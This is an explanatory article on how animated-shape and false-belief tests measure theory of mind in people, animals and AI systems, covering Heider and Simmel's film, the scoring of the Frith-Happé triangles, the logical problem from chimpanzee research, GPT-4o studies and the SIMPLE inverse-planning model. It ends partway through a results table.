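# What animated-shape tests show about theory of mind in machines, compared with false-belief tests

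## The two kinds of test and how they are scored

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Someone uses it when they see a colleague stop at the car, pat her pockets and walk back to the office, and think "she believes she left her keys on the desk". The definition varies slightly between studies. *Training for generalization in Theory of Mind* (Cavallini, Bianco and colleagues, 2015) includes the mental states people attribute to themselves as well as to others, while *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task* (Andersen, Rimvall and colleagues, 2022) mentions only other people's.

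Researchers have long used two kinds of test to measure theory of mind. In animated-shape tests, people watch geometric shapes move on a screen and say what happened. In false-belief tests, they hear a short story in which someone is wrong about the facts, and say what that person will think or do. Researchers now give both kinds of test to AI systems. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and it answers a question by producing a likely continuation. A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images or video.

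### The film of 1944

Animated-shape tests go back to a film that Heider and Simmel described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard, laid them on a lit glass plate, and photographed them after each small shift. The film lasts about two and a half minutes and shows only these shapes and a rectangle, the "house", with a section that opens and closes like a door.

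In Heider and Simmel's film, a large triangle goes into a house and shuts the door. A small triangle and a disc appear. The large triangle comes out, fights the small one and wins, while the disc slips into the house. The large triangle follows the disc in and chases it from corner to corner until the small triangle opens the door. The disc gets out, and it and the small triangle shut the large triangle in. The large triangle breaks free and chases them twice around the house. They leave the screen, and the large triangle batters the walls of the house until they break. This summary uses words like "fights" and "chases", as did Heider and Simmel's own. They acknowledged this and explained that a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow.

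Three groups of undergraduate women watched the film, each group twice. The 34 women in the first group were asked only to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. The exception used geometric terms, such as a triangle entering a rectangle, until near the end, when she called the large triangle "he". Nineteen of the 34 told a connected story.

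Heider and Simmel told the 36 people in the second group to treat the movements as the actions of people, and asked them ten questions. Their answers were strikingly similar. Thirty-five used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle. Twenty-seven called the disc timid, frightened or dependent, and 33 said that it went into the house out of fear or for protection. They agreed less on the reason for the fight. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, eleven women attributed the fight only to the large triangle's bad character, and one participant saw an angry mother whose two children had come home late.

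The third group, of 44 people, watched the film backwards and were also told to see the shapes as people. All but two did, but their stories varied widely. One viewer described Man, Woman and Evil in a cell that stood for Fate, and another described a prisoner and the people who had come to kill him.

These numbers are often overstated. Gottschall (2021), in *Our storytelling nature*, writes that 97 per cent of the 114 viewers saw a story. That percentage fits the 111 who described animate beings, but 80 of the 114 had been told to see persons. In the first group, the only one that shows what people do unprompted, 33 of 34 viewers described living beings and 19 told a connected story. The agreement on who was the villain is also less surprising given Heider's 1983 autobiography. Gottschall recounts that Heider wrote there that he had planned the small triangle and the disc as lovers or friends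 and the large triangle as a bully who intruded on them.

Heider and Simmel were less interested in the stories viewers told than in what on the screen produced them. In the fight, for example, the large triangle moves fast until it touches the small one, then stops just as the small one starts moving in the same direction. Viewers see the large triangle hit the small one. When the film is played in reverse, they see the small triangle hit the large one.

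Chasing is more ambiguous, because when shapes move in file without touching, the motion alone does not show whether the rear one is pursuing or the front one is leading. In the forward film, nearly everyone saw the large triangle chase the other two. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the earlier scenes, from which viewers had learned that the large triangle was stronger and that the two sides were enemies. In the reversed film, only nine viewers clearly saw the scene one way or the other. Four saw the pair chase the large triangle, and five saw the large triangle lead the pair.

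The motives viewers infer depend even more on the surroundings. A disc that enters a house may be hiding, searching or obeying, and Heider and Simmel wrote that "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves". They attributed viewers' answer that the disc was hiding to the fight going on beside it. Apart from reversing the film, they did not vary it to test these explanations, which they called tentative and based on their impressions from viewing it.

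A viewer may use the word "chase" for several reasons. She may have worked out what the triangle wants, recognised the bully from other stories and filled in the rest, or applied a label she already had for one shape moving fast behind another. The film cannot be used to distinguish these explanations, and Heider and Simmel did not design it for that purpose.

### The animated triangles

Nor did they mark anybody's answer right or wrong. The clips that Abell, Happé and Frith published in 2000, usually known as the Frith-Happé animations, do have intended answers. In the standard set there are twelve silent clips of 34 to 45 seconds, each with a big red triangle and a small blue one. As there are no faces and no speech, a viewer has only the movement to go on. The clips fall into three conditions, with four in each:

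- In random movement the triangles do not interact. In one clip of this kind they travel in straight lines like billiard balls.
- In goal-directed interaction each triangle responds to what the other does. One clip shows a chase, and Cavallini and colleagues list the others as following, fighting and dancing.
- In mental interaction one triangle tries to change what the other thinks or feels. In one clip the big triangle coaxes the little one out of an enclosure. In the others a triangle persuades, surprises or mocks its partner.

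The first two conditions are controls. Without them, a person who attributes feelings to anything that moves would seem excellent at understanding minds. Describing feelings in the random clips counts as a mistake, because nothing in those clips suggests them.

Viewers describe each clip in their own words, and raters give the description two scores. The intentionality score, from 0 to 5, measures how far the description uses mental-state language. Andersen and colleagues spell out the levels and match them to the three conditions:

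| Intentionality score | What the description conveys | Condition it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Movement without purpose ("they just move around") | Random movement |
| 1 | A deliberate act that involves no one else | Random movement |
| 2 | A deliberate act together with another | Goal-directed interaction |
| 3 | A deliberate act in response to what the other does | Goal-directed interaction |
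| 4 | A deliberate act in response to what the other thinks or feels | Mental interaction |
| 5 | A deliberate act meant to change what the other thinks or feels ("the big triangle tries to persuade the small triangle") | Mental interaction |

A high intentionality score is therefore not good in itself. On a random clip the right score is low.

The appropriateness score measures how well the description fits what the makers of the clip meant to show. For the coaxing clip, "the big one is gently getting the little one to come outside" would get full marks, and "they are both bouncing around at random" would get zero. A description can use plenty of mental-state language and still score low on appropriateness, as when a viewer of the coaxing clip says that the little triangle is plotting to make the big one jealous.

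The scoring rules come from *Movement and Mind* (Castelli, 2000), a brain-imaging study in which six healthy adults watched such animations. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which gave the clips to nine AI models, reports that human raters in the original procedure knew each clip's condition and script. Raters need the script to judge appropriateness, but knowing it could lead them to read a vague phrase generously when they score intentionality.

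### Typical and autistic adults

Later work uses a 2002 comparison by Castelli and colleagues as its benchmark. The researchers scanned ten autistic adults of normal or higher intelligence, and a comparison group without autism, as both groups watched the animations. The autistic group showed less activity in brain regions that usually respond when people think about other minds. According to figures that Zhang and colleagues take from the study, the typical adults' descriptions of the mental-interaction clips averaged 4.3 for intentionality and 1.7 for appropriateness, while the autistic adults' averaged 2.9 and 0.5. The two groups' profiles coincided on the goal-directed clips.

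Going by the mean intentionality scores and the table of levels, the typical adults mostly described triangles that respond to each other's thoughts and feelings or try to change them. The average autistic description was near level 3, where one triangle responds only to what the other does.

The appropriateness means are harder to interpret because, unlike the intentionality means, they come from a scale whose maximum score varies between published versions. Andersen and colleagues score from 0 to 3, as do Zhang and colleagues, and both groups trace the rule to Castelli's 2000 study. *A narrative sequencing and mentalizing training for adults with autism* (Bylemans, Heleven and colleagues, 2022) scores the same kind of clip from 0 to 2. A mean of 1.7 is close to the maximum on the shorter scale but only slightly more than half the maximum on the longer one. The 2002 figures more likely come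 from the shorter scale, because healthy adults should do well on clips designed for people to understand, but the size of the means is weak evidence. Comparing them with scores out of 3 requires knowing which scale was used.

Ten people is also a small group, and larger studies have found smaller differences. Andersen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Wilson that pooled 3,099 children and adults. The autistic participants scored lower, but the gap was small, and it appeared on the control clips as well as on the mental ones. The control clips demand no mind-reading, so some of the difference comes from something else, perhaps attention or ease with words.

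Andersen and colleagues tested 1,546 Danish adolescents, 54 of whom had an autism diagnosis. Their raters agreed well with one another, but scores on the four clips within a condition were much less consistent. On the mental clips, Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when scores on a test's items rise and fall together, was 0.51 for intentionality and 0.54 for appropriateness. This may be partly because most of the adolescents did well, so their scores varied little. The scores only weakly separated the autistic adolescents from the others, and Andersen and colleagues doubt that the test can identify limited theory of mind in the general population.

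White and colleagues introduced a quicker version in 2011. Viewers sort each clip into one of the three conditions and then, for the mental clips, choose from five options how each triangle feels at the end. This version needs no raters and depends much less on fluent speech, but a viewer who guesses at random will sort one clip in three correctly on average. Scores on the two versions correlated only weakly in the Danish sample, so a good result on one does not reliably predict a good result on the other.

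Even the intended answers are open to some dispute. The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels* describes an analysis by Finn and colleagues of 1,049 adults who had watched ten short animations, half of which the researchers had labelled social. Almost all viewers agreed that the billiard-ball clip was not social, but their judgements of some other clips did not match the labels. Finn's group concluded that it makes more sense to call a response more or less typical than correct. Strictly speaking, an appropriateness score measures how closely a response agrees with what the people who made the clip intended.

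### False-belief stories

The second kind of test leaves less room for interpretation. It belongs to what Baron-Cohen (2000), in *Cognitive neuroscience of autism*, calls first-order tests, which ask what one person thinks, knows, intends or desires. The best-known example involves a moved object:

> Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne takes the marble out and puts it in a box. Sally comes back to get her marble. Where will she look first?

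The answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the marble move. Bowler and Thommen (2000) trace the task to Wimmer and Perner's 1983 work and its first use with autistic children to a 1985 study. In later samples, between 15 and 55 per cent of autistic children passed, and the rate could reach 100 per cent among older or more able autistic people.

The other standard version uses unexpected contents. A child opens a sweet packet and finds pencils in it. The experimenter closes the packet and asks what a friend who has never looked inside will think it holds. The correct answer is sweets. In the first version something changes without the character seeing it, and in the second the packet is misleading, but in both the person tested knows something the character does not and has to answer from the character's point of view.

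The belief has to be false so that someone who thinks about Sally's mind answers differently from someone who just reports where the marble is. If the marble had stayed where she left it, both would correctly answer "in the basket."

False-belief stories alone do not rule out every shortcut. A child or a machine might always name the first place the story mentions, or might have learned that the answer in such stories is where the object used to be. Either habit yields a perfect score without any thought about what Sally saw. Researchers therefore add true-belief controls, in which, as Bylemans and colleagues describe, the character observes the change instead of missing it. If Sally watches through the window as Anne moves the marble, she will look in the box, and always naming the first place gives the wrong answer. Always naming the marble's real position gives the right answer here but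 the wrong one in the original story. To get both right, a child or a machine must keep track of what Sally has seen or use a cleverer shortcut.

False-belief tests are simpler to score than the triangles because there is one right answer and no rater has to weigh up phrases. But a single word gives very little evidence of how somebody arrived at it, and a person who guesses between two places will be right half the time.

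### Two tests and one ability

The two kinds of test differ in how much information they provide. Sally's story names the people and states who left the room and when. The reader then answers a question about one belief, and a careful reader can deduce the answer. Someone watching the triangles has to recognize that there are two agents, work out what each is after, and put it into words without any hint that the description should mention thoughts or feelings. The difference does not depend on whether a test uses words or images, since false-belief tests can also be visual. Bylemans and colleagues presented false-belief scenarios as sets of four pictures, which participants had to put in order.

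Psychologists use both tests to measure theory of mind in people. People have spent their lives watching others move and hearing stories about them, so it is reasonable to suppose that both tests draw on the same ability. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, in which stories like Sally's are common. A vision-language model has also learned from images, but it may not connect them with what it learned from text in the way a person does. It is therefore unclear whether the two tests measure the same thing in a machine.

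## When a correct answer is evidence of mental-state inference

Suppose a clip shows a circle pushing a small triangle, and a big triangle then chasing the circle. Asked why the big triangle does this, a viewer answers that it is angry with the circle for pushing its friend, which is what the clip's makers intended. The viewer could have reached this correct answer in at least three ways.

One is mental-state inference, in which the viewer works out which beliefs, desires or intentions would have produced the chase. The big triangle saw the push, so it believes the circle attacked the small triangle. If it cares about the small triangle, it has a reason to be angry and to chase the circle. Inverse planning, a method for inferring goals and beliefs from movement, turns this reasoning into a calculation.

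Another is a narrative template, a learned story pattern that supplies motives once a few of its elements appear. The viewer spots an aggressor, a smaller victim and a bigger third party who goes after the aggressor. In many stories that third party is an angry protector, so the viewer calls the big triangle angry without considering what the triangle saw.

Cue recognition requires even less, because it maps visible features directly to labels. A viewer can apply the label "pushing" when one shape touches another and the other moves off, and "chasing" when one shape moves fast behind another and closes the distance. Even "angry" could be such a label, if the viewer has often encountered the word with a collision followed by a fast approach.

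On the original clip all three lead to the same answer. Changes to the clip can separate them:

| Change to the clip | Mental-state inference | Narrative template | Cue recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chase comes before the push | The push cannot be the reason for the chase, so the viewer looks for another | Still an angry protector, unless the order of events is part of the template | Still "chasing" and "pushing", because each movement looks the same |
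| A wall with a gap at one end separates the big triangle from the circle | The big triangle will go round through the gap, and is still after the circle while it does | The big triangle will keep after the circle, by no particular route | Not "chasing" while the big triangle moves away from the circle |
| The big triangle is inside a closed, windowless house during the push and comes out afterwards | It does not know about the push, so the viewer looks for another reason | Still an angry protector | Still "chasing", and still "angry" if a push before a chase is the cue for that word |

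Heider and Simmel ran their film backwards, which reversed each movement as well as the order of events. Swapping the two scenes leaves each movement as it was, so if the answer changes, the order of events must be the reason.

The table describes a simple version of each explanation. A viewer may know a template in which the protector must see the attack, or may have learned a cue that takes walls into account. Anyone who proposes such a refinement needs some reason to think the viewer has it.

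### Goals without beliefs

The wall scene is a weaker test of mental-state inference than the house scene. To expect the detour, a viewer needs to know where the big triangle is heading and where the wall stands, but does not need to attribute any mental state to the triangle. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, call this way of understanding action the teleological stance. In this stance, an end state explains an action only if the action is the most reasonable way to reach it given the physical obstacles.

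Their evidence comes from infants of nine and twelve months, who watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to approach a large circle. After the researchers removed the rectangle, the infants looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it took a new, straight path. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. If the infants had learned only what the movement looked like, the familiar jump should have surprised them less. They seem instead to have expected the circle to reach the same goal by the best route now available.

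*Teleological understanding of actions*, a later chapter by Csibra and Gergely, argues that even infants who simply expect things to take the shortest path have already attributed a goal, because a path is the shortest only relative to a destination. Infants also consider more than path length. They prefer actions with fewer steps, and do not always count a shorter route as better if it means squeezing through a narrow opening. When one-year-olds see a shape jump on its way to a goal but cannot see what is beneath it, they infer that there is a barrier.

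None of this requires the infant to think that the circle wants anything or believes that the rectangle is solid. The infant can treat the obstacle and the goal as parts of the world. Csibra and Gergely illustrate the difference with the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" refers to an outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" refers to the chicken's mental state. Most people would accept either answer, so a viewer's choice of words is poor evidence of whether they are thinking of an outcome or a mental state.

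The teleological stance stops working when an agent is wrong about the facts. Suppose the circle slips out of the back of a house and the big triangle, which did not notice, goes on searching inside. The search is a poor way to catch the circle, and it makes sense only if the big triangle believes the circle is still there. Csibra and Gergely think children come to attribute mental states because of cases like this, and because of pretence. They compare the step to the introduction of imaginary numbers, which let mathematicians take square roots of negative numbers while still treating ordinary numbers as before. In the later chapter, they suggest that even adults do not normally appeal to mental states unless they have reason to think an agent's view of things differs from the facts.

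The animated-triangle clips therefore require different kinds of reasoning in different conditions. A viewer can correctly describe a chase or a fight with the teleological stance alone, but coaxing and deceiving involve changing what another agent thinks or feels. In 1998 Csibra and Gergely predicted that autistic children would pass tests that require only teleological reasoning, though nobody had yet given them such tests. Castelli's 2002 result fits the prediction, since the autistic and typical adults in her study had matching profiles on the goal-directed clips. Wilson's meta-analysis fits it less well, because it found a gap between autistic and typical participants on the control clips too.

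### The logical problem

Research on chimpanzees gives a reason to doubt that the house example in the table isolates mental-state inference, even though the answer depends on what the big triangle saw.

In experiments by Hare, Call and Tomasello, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter hid food between them. The low-ranking animal went for the food more often when it alone had watched. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, dispute the natural conclusion that it knew what its rival had and had not seen. They point out that the animal could have followed a rule about behaviour, such as staying away from food that a dominant has faced. In another version, the experimenters replaced the dominant that had watched with one that had not. Povinelli and Vonk explain this version with the rule that an animal that was present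 will probably go for the food and one that was absent probably will not.

The argument applies far beyond chimpanzees. Halina (2015) sets it out in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, although she rejects its conclusion. Nobody can observe mental states directly, so a mind reader has to start from an observable situation, *s*. The mind reader infers a mental state, *m*, from *s* and predicts a behaviour, *b*, from *m*. But anyone who knows both links also knows that *s* leads to *b*, and could make the same prediction without considering *m*.

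Philosophers call this the logical problem. In *Mindreading Animals*, Robert Lurz examined the experiments on apes, monkeys, dolphins, and crows and their relatives. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concluded that a behaviour-reading account can explain the results of every kind of experiment in use as well as a mind-reading account can.

Such a rule is easy to write for the clip with the house: "if one shape pushes another, a bigger shape with a clear straight line to the push will chase the pusher in anger." A viewer who follows this rule will correctly avoid saying that the shut-in triangle is angry about the push, even without any notion of seeing or knowing. A rule can also predict where Sally will look for her marble: "people look for a thing where it was when they were last beside it."

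The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) cites work from 2018 in which simple artificial neural networks passed some demanding nonverbal false-belief tests. These networks lacked much of the mental machinery that researchers assume humans and animals share, so passing may not require a concept of belief.

### Replies to the logical problem

Povinelli and Vonk themselves suggest a test, adapted from an idea of Cecilia Heyes, to tell whether a chimpanzee is inferring what others see or only following rules about their behavior. The chimpanzee first plays with a red bucket and a blue one. With the red bucket over her head she sees nothing, but she can see through the blue one. She can then beg for food from either of two people, each wearing one of the buckets. She has never seen anyone wear them before. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, no rule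 about how others behave in buckets can explain it, so she must have used her own experience to work out what the person can see.

Researchers have since run similar tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a positive result with chimpanzees and coloured boxes. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) reports another with ravens and peepholes. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* reports a negative result. The positive results have not persuaded every sceptic. The philosopher Kristin Andrews had already objected in 2005 that an animal could learn that it can do things in one bucket but not in the other, and expect the same of others, without thinking about seeing.

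A language model cannot take this test because the test relies on the subject's own experience of wearing a bucket, which a model does not have. A tester can instead make up a fact, for example that triangles can see through striped walls and circles cannot, and check whether the model's answers about what each shape knows follow from it. A model that relied on a fixed rule about lines of sight would answer incorrectly. This version still does not test whether the model can infer someone else's experience from its own, which was central to Povinelli and Vonk's proposal.

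Halina argues instead that no experiment could satisfy sceptics. Even a perfect mind reader would have to rely on observable signs, so a sceptic could always explain its success by a rule about those signs. The same difficulty affects every science that refers to things nobody can observe directly, and scientists do not give up their theories because of it.

Halina's solution is to look at many experiments together. Someone may be unable to see an object because their eyes are closed, their head is turned or a barrier is in the way. These situations have no visible feature in common, so an animal that treats them all alike is probably responding to the fact that the person cannot see the object. Halina adds that sceptics usually propose a behaviour rule only after seeing a result, so their account predicts nothing new.

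Both sides of the chimpanzee debate appeal to parsimony, the preference for the simpler explanation. The article *Snipping or Editing?* sets out Elliott Sober's version of the sceptics' case. In the mind-reading account, what the animal observes leads it to form beliefs about its rival's behaviour and its rival's mind, and these beliefs guide what it does. The behaviour-reading account leaves out the beliefs about the mind, so it is simpler for a single experiment. The comparison changes across many experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fletcher and Carruthers found that the sceptics needed at least nine separate rules to explain the chimpanzee results, while a single ability to attribute mental states might be enough.

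Counting rules is less persuasive for language models than for chimpanzees. Nine rules are a lot to assume in a chimpanzee, which has to inherit each one or learn it from experience, but a model trained on an enormous amount of text could have learned thousands. Halina's argument from varied tasks applies to models better than rule counting does, but only if the tasks are unlike anything in the training text, and outsiders rarely know what that text contained.

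### Weighing a result

These arguments suggest that a result, however impressive, supports one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second.

This works only if someone estimates the probabilities before seeing the result. A behaviour rule made up afterwards can fit any result perfectly, but it was improbable to begin with because it is only one of a great many rules the viewer might have had. Halina makes a related point in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (2015), using the idea of severe testing. A test of a hypothesis is severe if the hypothesis would probably fail it if it were false. She argues that the animal experiments severely test the mind-reading hypothesis but not its rivals. Fitting the results is therefore weak support for a behaviour rule.

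This example uses invented figures to show how the likelihood rule works. Suppose a system describes a set of clips, exactly one of the three explanations accounts for its answers, and each explanation is equally likely at the start. The system gets a high score. The testers then change the clips so that the answers should change, for instance by shutting the big triangle inside the house during the push, but the system gives the same answers as before.

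| Explanation | Probability of a high score | After the high score | Probability of an unchanged answer | After the unchanged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-state inference | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Narrative template | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Cue recognition | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.31 |

Multiplying each starting probability of one third by the probability of a high score gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing these by their total, 0.8, gives updated probabilities of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, which add up to one. Multiplying those by the probabilities of an unchanged answer, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6, gives 0.0375, 0.3 and 0.15. Dividing these by their total, 0.4875, gives the last column, which adds up to slightly more than one because of rounding.

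The high score makes mental-state inference a little more probable, but only because it makes cue recognition less probable. It doesn't help distinguish mental-state inference from a narrative template. The unchanged answer cuts the probability of mental-state inference to about a fifth of what it was. If the answer had changed, the same figures would have given mental-state inference a probability of 0.66, a template 0.15, and cues 0.20.

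This conclusion depends on the estimated probabilities. If the changed clip also follows a familiar story, a template may produce the new answer as readily as mental-state inference does, and the change no longer helps to tell them apart. The system may also fail to notice the change, which is a real risk with video. Suppose it misses half of all changes and gives its old answer whenever it does. The probabilities of an unchanged answer become 0.55, 0.9 and 0.8, and the probabilities of the three explanations become 0.28, 0.45 and 0.27. An unchanged answer then leaves mental-state inference at 0.28 instead of 0.08. Testers therefore need to ask separately whether the system saw the house and noticed who was in it.

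### Overlapping explanations

The calculation assumes that exactly one explanation is true, which is unlikely for people. A viewer has to recognise a chase before wondering about the motive, so mental-state inference usually starts from cues. Somebody may also work out a motive once and later recall it as part of a familiar story. Povinelli and Vonk suspect that humans have an old system for classifying behaviour, which chimpanzees share, working alongside a newer one that adds mental states. Csibra and Gergely propose that people attribute a desire by first finding the goal that makes sense of an action and then treating it as something the agent wants.

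It is more useful to ask what a particular answer depended on, because a system may infer mental states for one clip and rely on a template for the next, and a total score would not show the difference. If the answer changes when the big triangle can't see the push, but stays the same when the colours or wording change, then it depended on what the big triangle could know.

Some abilities fall between the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill's proposal for a minimal theory of mind, which tracks where each agent last saw an object. This is enough to pass some false-belief tests, but not to follow how an object appears to someone, as when a person mistakes one object for another. Apperly and Butterfill therefore recommend looking at the pattern of errors as well as the successes. A system with only the minimal ability should do well on tests involving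 moved objects and poorly on those involving mistaken appearances.

### Process, representation or behaviour

Some people use "mental-state inference" to mean a pattern of behaviour in which a system's answers vary with what others see, want or believe, across many situations. There is less disagreement about mental-state inference in this sense. Halina notes that even leading sceptics agree that chimpanzees act as if they understood that others can see.

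Others mean an internal representation of another's mental state. Halina quotes a modest definition from Penn and Povinelli (2007), which requires only an internal variable that changes reliably with the other's mental state and that the system can use to infer changes in that state. But such a variable will also change with the cues that accompany the mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks researchers agree on the data and that their whole dispute is about when something represents a mental state rather than the signs of one.

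Saying that a system works out which beliefs and desires produced an action is a stronger claim than saying it gives a certain pattern of answers, because it is a claim about the process behind them. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) urge the same caution about AI generally, separating the question of how well a system performs from the question of which capacities underlie its performance.

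In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tried to test for mental-state inference through GPT-4o's behaviour. They reasoned that a system with a working model of how minds cause behaviour should apply that model consistently across situations, and should be able to use it to predict actions from mental states and infer mental states from actions. The model need not match the one humans use, or even be correct.

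One study gave the language model GPT-4o stories about a character who stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The stories covered all 243 combinations of what the containers held, what the character believed they held and which fruit he liked. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. Its predictions agreed best with a set of rules that combined beliefs, desires and effort as people are thought to do. Under the likelihood rule, this agreement should be treated with caution, because those rules predict "the box" in 85 per cent of cases, so a system that always chose the nearer container would also get most answers right. GPT-4o did better than that, since it sometimes correctly predicted that he would walk to the basket.

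Muchovej and colleagues then set the same problem at a film festival, replacing the containers with two screenings, one in 5 minutes and one in 90, and the fruit with action and romance films. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When it had to infer mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires. Within each setting, it also did not reliably predict an action from the belief or desire it had inferred from that action.

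The mismatch within each setting is the stronger evidence. A long wait and a short walk are different kinds of inconvenience, and a system with a single sound model of other minds might weigh them differently, which would lower the correlation between settings. It is harder to see why such a system would contradict itself about the same box and basket. The tests date from November 2024 and cover only GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

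## Inferring goals from motion by inverse planning

Muchovej and colleagues could judge GPT-4o only by its answers, because a language model's inner workings do not plainly show how it reached them. A program written to infer goals is easier to assess, since its code sets out every step. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a program, called SIMPLE, which infers from the paths of two moving shapes what each is trying to do and whether they are friends or enemies. It uses inverse planning, which infers an agent's goals by looking for those that would lead a rational planner to behave as observed.

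### From a path to a goal

Inverse planning applies Bayes' rule:

P(h | s) ∝ P(s | h) P(h)

Here *s* is the observed motion and *h* is a hypothesis about the goal behind it. P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the motion, and P(s | h) is the probability of the motion if the hypothesis is true. Combining them, as in the earlier example with three explanations of a high score, gives P(h | s), the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the motion.

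P(h) is often easy to choose, for instance by treating all goals as equally likely. P(s | h) is harder, and calculating it requires planning. The program takes a candidate goal, computes the path a sensible agent with that goal would follow, and measures how far that path lies from the one on the screen. SIMPLE converts the distance into a probability with the formula e^(−β × distance), where the constant β sets how heavily a mismatch counts.

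Suppose a shape moves across a room with a red square in one corner and a yellow square in another, and before it moves, both are equally likely to be its goal. The simulated path to the red square lies 0.5 units from the observed path, and the one to the yellow square lies 1.6 units away. With β = 1, the two likelihoods are e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, and e^(−1.6), or about 0.20. The probability that the shape is heading for the red square is 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.20), or about 0.75. If the yellow square had been three times as likely as the red one at the start, the two goals would now be about equally probable.

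If a wall is in the way, the simulated path goes around it, so a detour can fit the hypothesis "heading for the red square" very well. Under the formula, two hypotheses that predict the same path have equal likelihoods, so observing that path doesn't change their relative probabilities. This happens when Heider and Simmel's shapes move one behind another.

*Neural Representations of Social Interactivity* (Torabian, Pyles and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of this approach by Ullman and colleagues (2009). People watched one agent move towards one of two objects while a second agent helped or hindered it. A model that inferred the agents' social goals matched people's judgements better than a model based on distances. Distance alone is a weak baseline, however, so the result left open whether a model using a richer set of visual cues would do as well.

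### How SIMPLE works

Netanyahu and colleagues tested SIMPLE on PHASE, a set of 500 computer-generated clips in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. Each clip lasts 10 to 25 seconds and shows two agents in a room with walls, up to two circles that they may be able to move, and a coloured square, called a landmark, in each corner. For each clip, the researchers first give each agent a size, a strength and a goal, such as taking the blue circle to the red landmark. A planner then chooses the agent's actions, and a physics engine computes their effects.

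PHASE has an advantage over the animated-triangles test because each agent's goal was set in the program that moved the shapes. Answers can be scored against those goals rather than against what an animator hoped to convey.

An agent can also have the goal of helping or hindering the other. Netanyahu and colleagues express this with a weight, α, in the agent's reward, the quantity that its planner tries to maximise:

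reward = (1 − |α|) × (progress on own goal) + α × (progress on the other's goal) + (a term for the cost of acting)

With α = 0, an agent pursues only its own goal. With α = 1, the first term disappears and the agent gains only from the other's progress, so it helps. With α = −1, it gains from the other's failure, so it hinders. The formula does not specify which actions count as helping. In one clip, a green agent is too large to get past a barrier, so the red agent brings the circle round to it and they carry the circle on together. In another clip, helping might mean pushing, or fetching something else.

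Agents see only what is in a cone in front of them, and walls block their view. They plan using 50 guesses about where unseen objects might be, and they update these guesses as they look around. An agent sent to fetch a circle it has not seen will search nearby first, even if the circle is on the far side of the room.

To infer goals from a finished clip, SIMPLE runs this process many times with different settings. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, describe the steps:

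1. SIMPLE starts with 15 hypotheses. Each specifies both agents' goals, whether either is helping or hindering, and how strong each is. It favours goals that an agent reached or moved towards, chooses the relation at random, and estimates strength from speeds and accelerations using a small neural network.
2. For each hypothesis, the planner picks an immediate subgoal for each agent, such as taking hold of a circle, and then an action, such as pushing in one of eight directions.
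3. The physics engine works out what happens next. A weak agent may fail to shift a heavy circle, for example. Repeating the second and third steps produces a complete simulated clip.
4. SIMPLE measures how far everything in the simulated clip is from its position in the real one at each moment, and adds up the distances.
5. It picks a short stretch of the clip, usually one where the simulation went badly wrong, and uses the motion there to suggest a new hypothesis. It simulates that hypothesis too. It then keeps either the old one or the new one by a sampling rule that favours a better fit but sometimes accepts a worse one, so that the search does not get stuck.
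6. After six rounds of revision, it weights the surviving hypotheses by how well they fit. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the hypotheses that include it.

SIMPLE uses β = 0.05, much lower than in the example above, because it adds up distances over a whole clip. With that value, one hypothesis's total distance has to be 22 units larger than another's to produce the same three-to-one odds.

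The fifth step focuses on short stretches of motion because some moments are more informative than others. After one agent blocks another, it can be hard to tell where the blocked agent was going, but its path before they met may make that clear.

SIMPLE therefore relies on cues as well as planning. In the first and fifth steps, an agent's movement towards a landmark suggests that the landmark is its goal, much as closeness and speed might suggest the label "chasing". But SIMPLE uses the cue only to choose which hypotheses to test. A hypothesis gets a high probability only if agents with the hypothesized goals would have moved roughly as the observed agents did.

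SIMPLE therefore clearly infers mental states when it infers goals, but its treatment of beliefs is more limited. It derives each agent's beliefs from what that agent could have seen and does not use the agent's behaviour to revise them, so it does not infer beliefs and desires together, which is harder. The agents also know each other's goals, and their rewards do not depend on what the other thinks or feels. PHASE includes helping, chasing and blocking, but nothing like the coaxing and deceiving in the mental-interaction clips.

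### People and programs on the same clips

Netanyahu and colleagues set aside 100 of the 500 clips for testing. Eighty of these had room layouts that did not appear in the others, and nine showed kinds of interaction that appeared nowhere else. They compared SIMPLE with people and with two neural networks that other researchers had designed to recognise group activities:

| | Goals correct | Relation correct |
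|---|---|---|
| People (most common answer) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SIMPLE | 0.87 | 0.88 |
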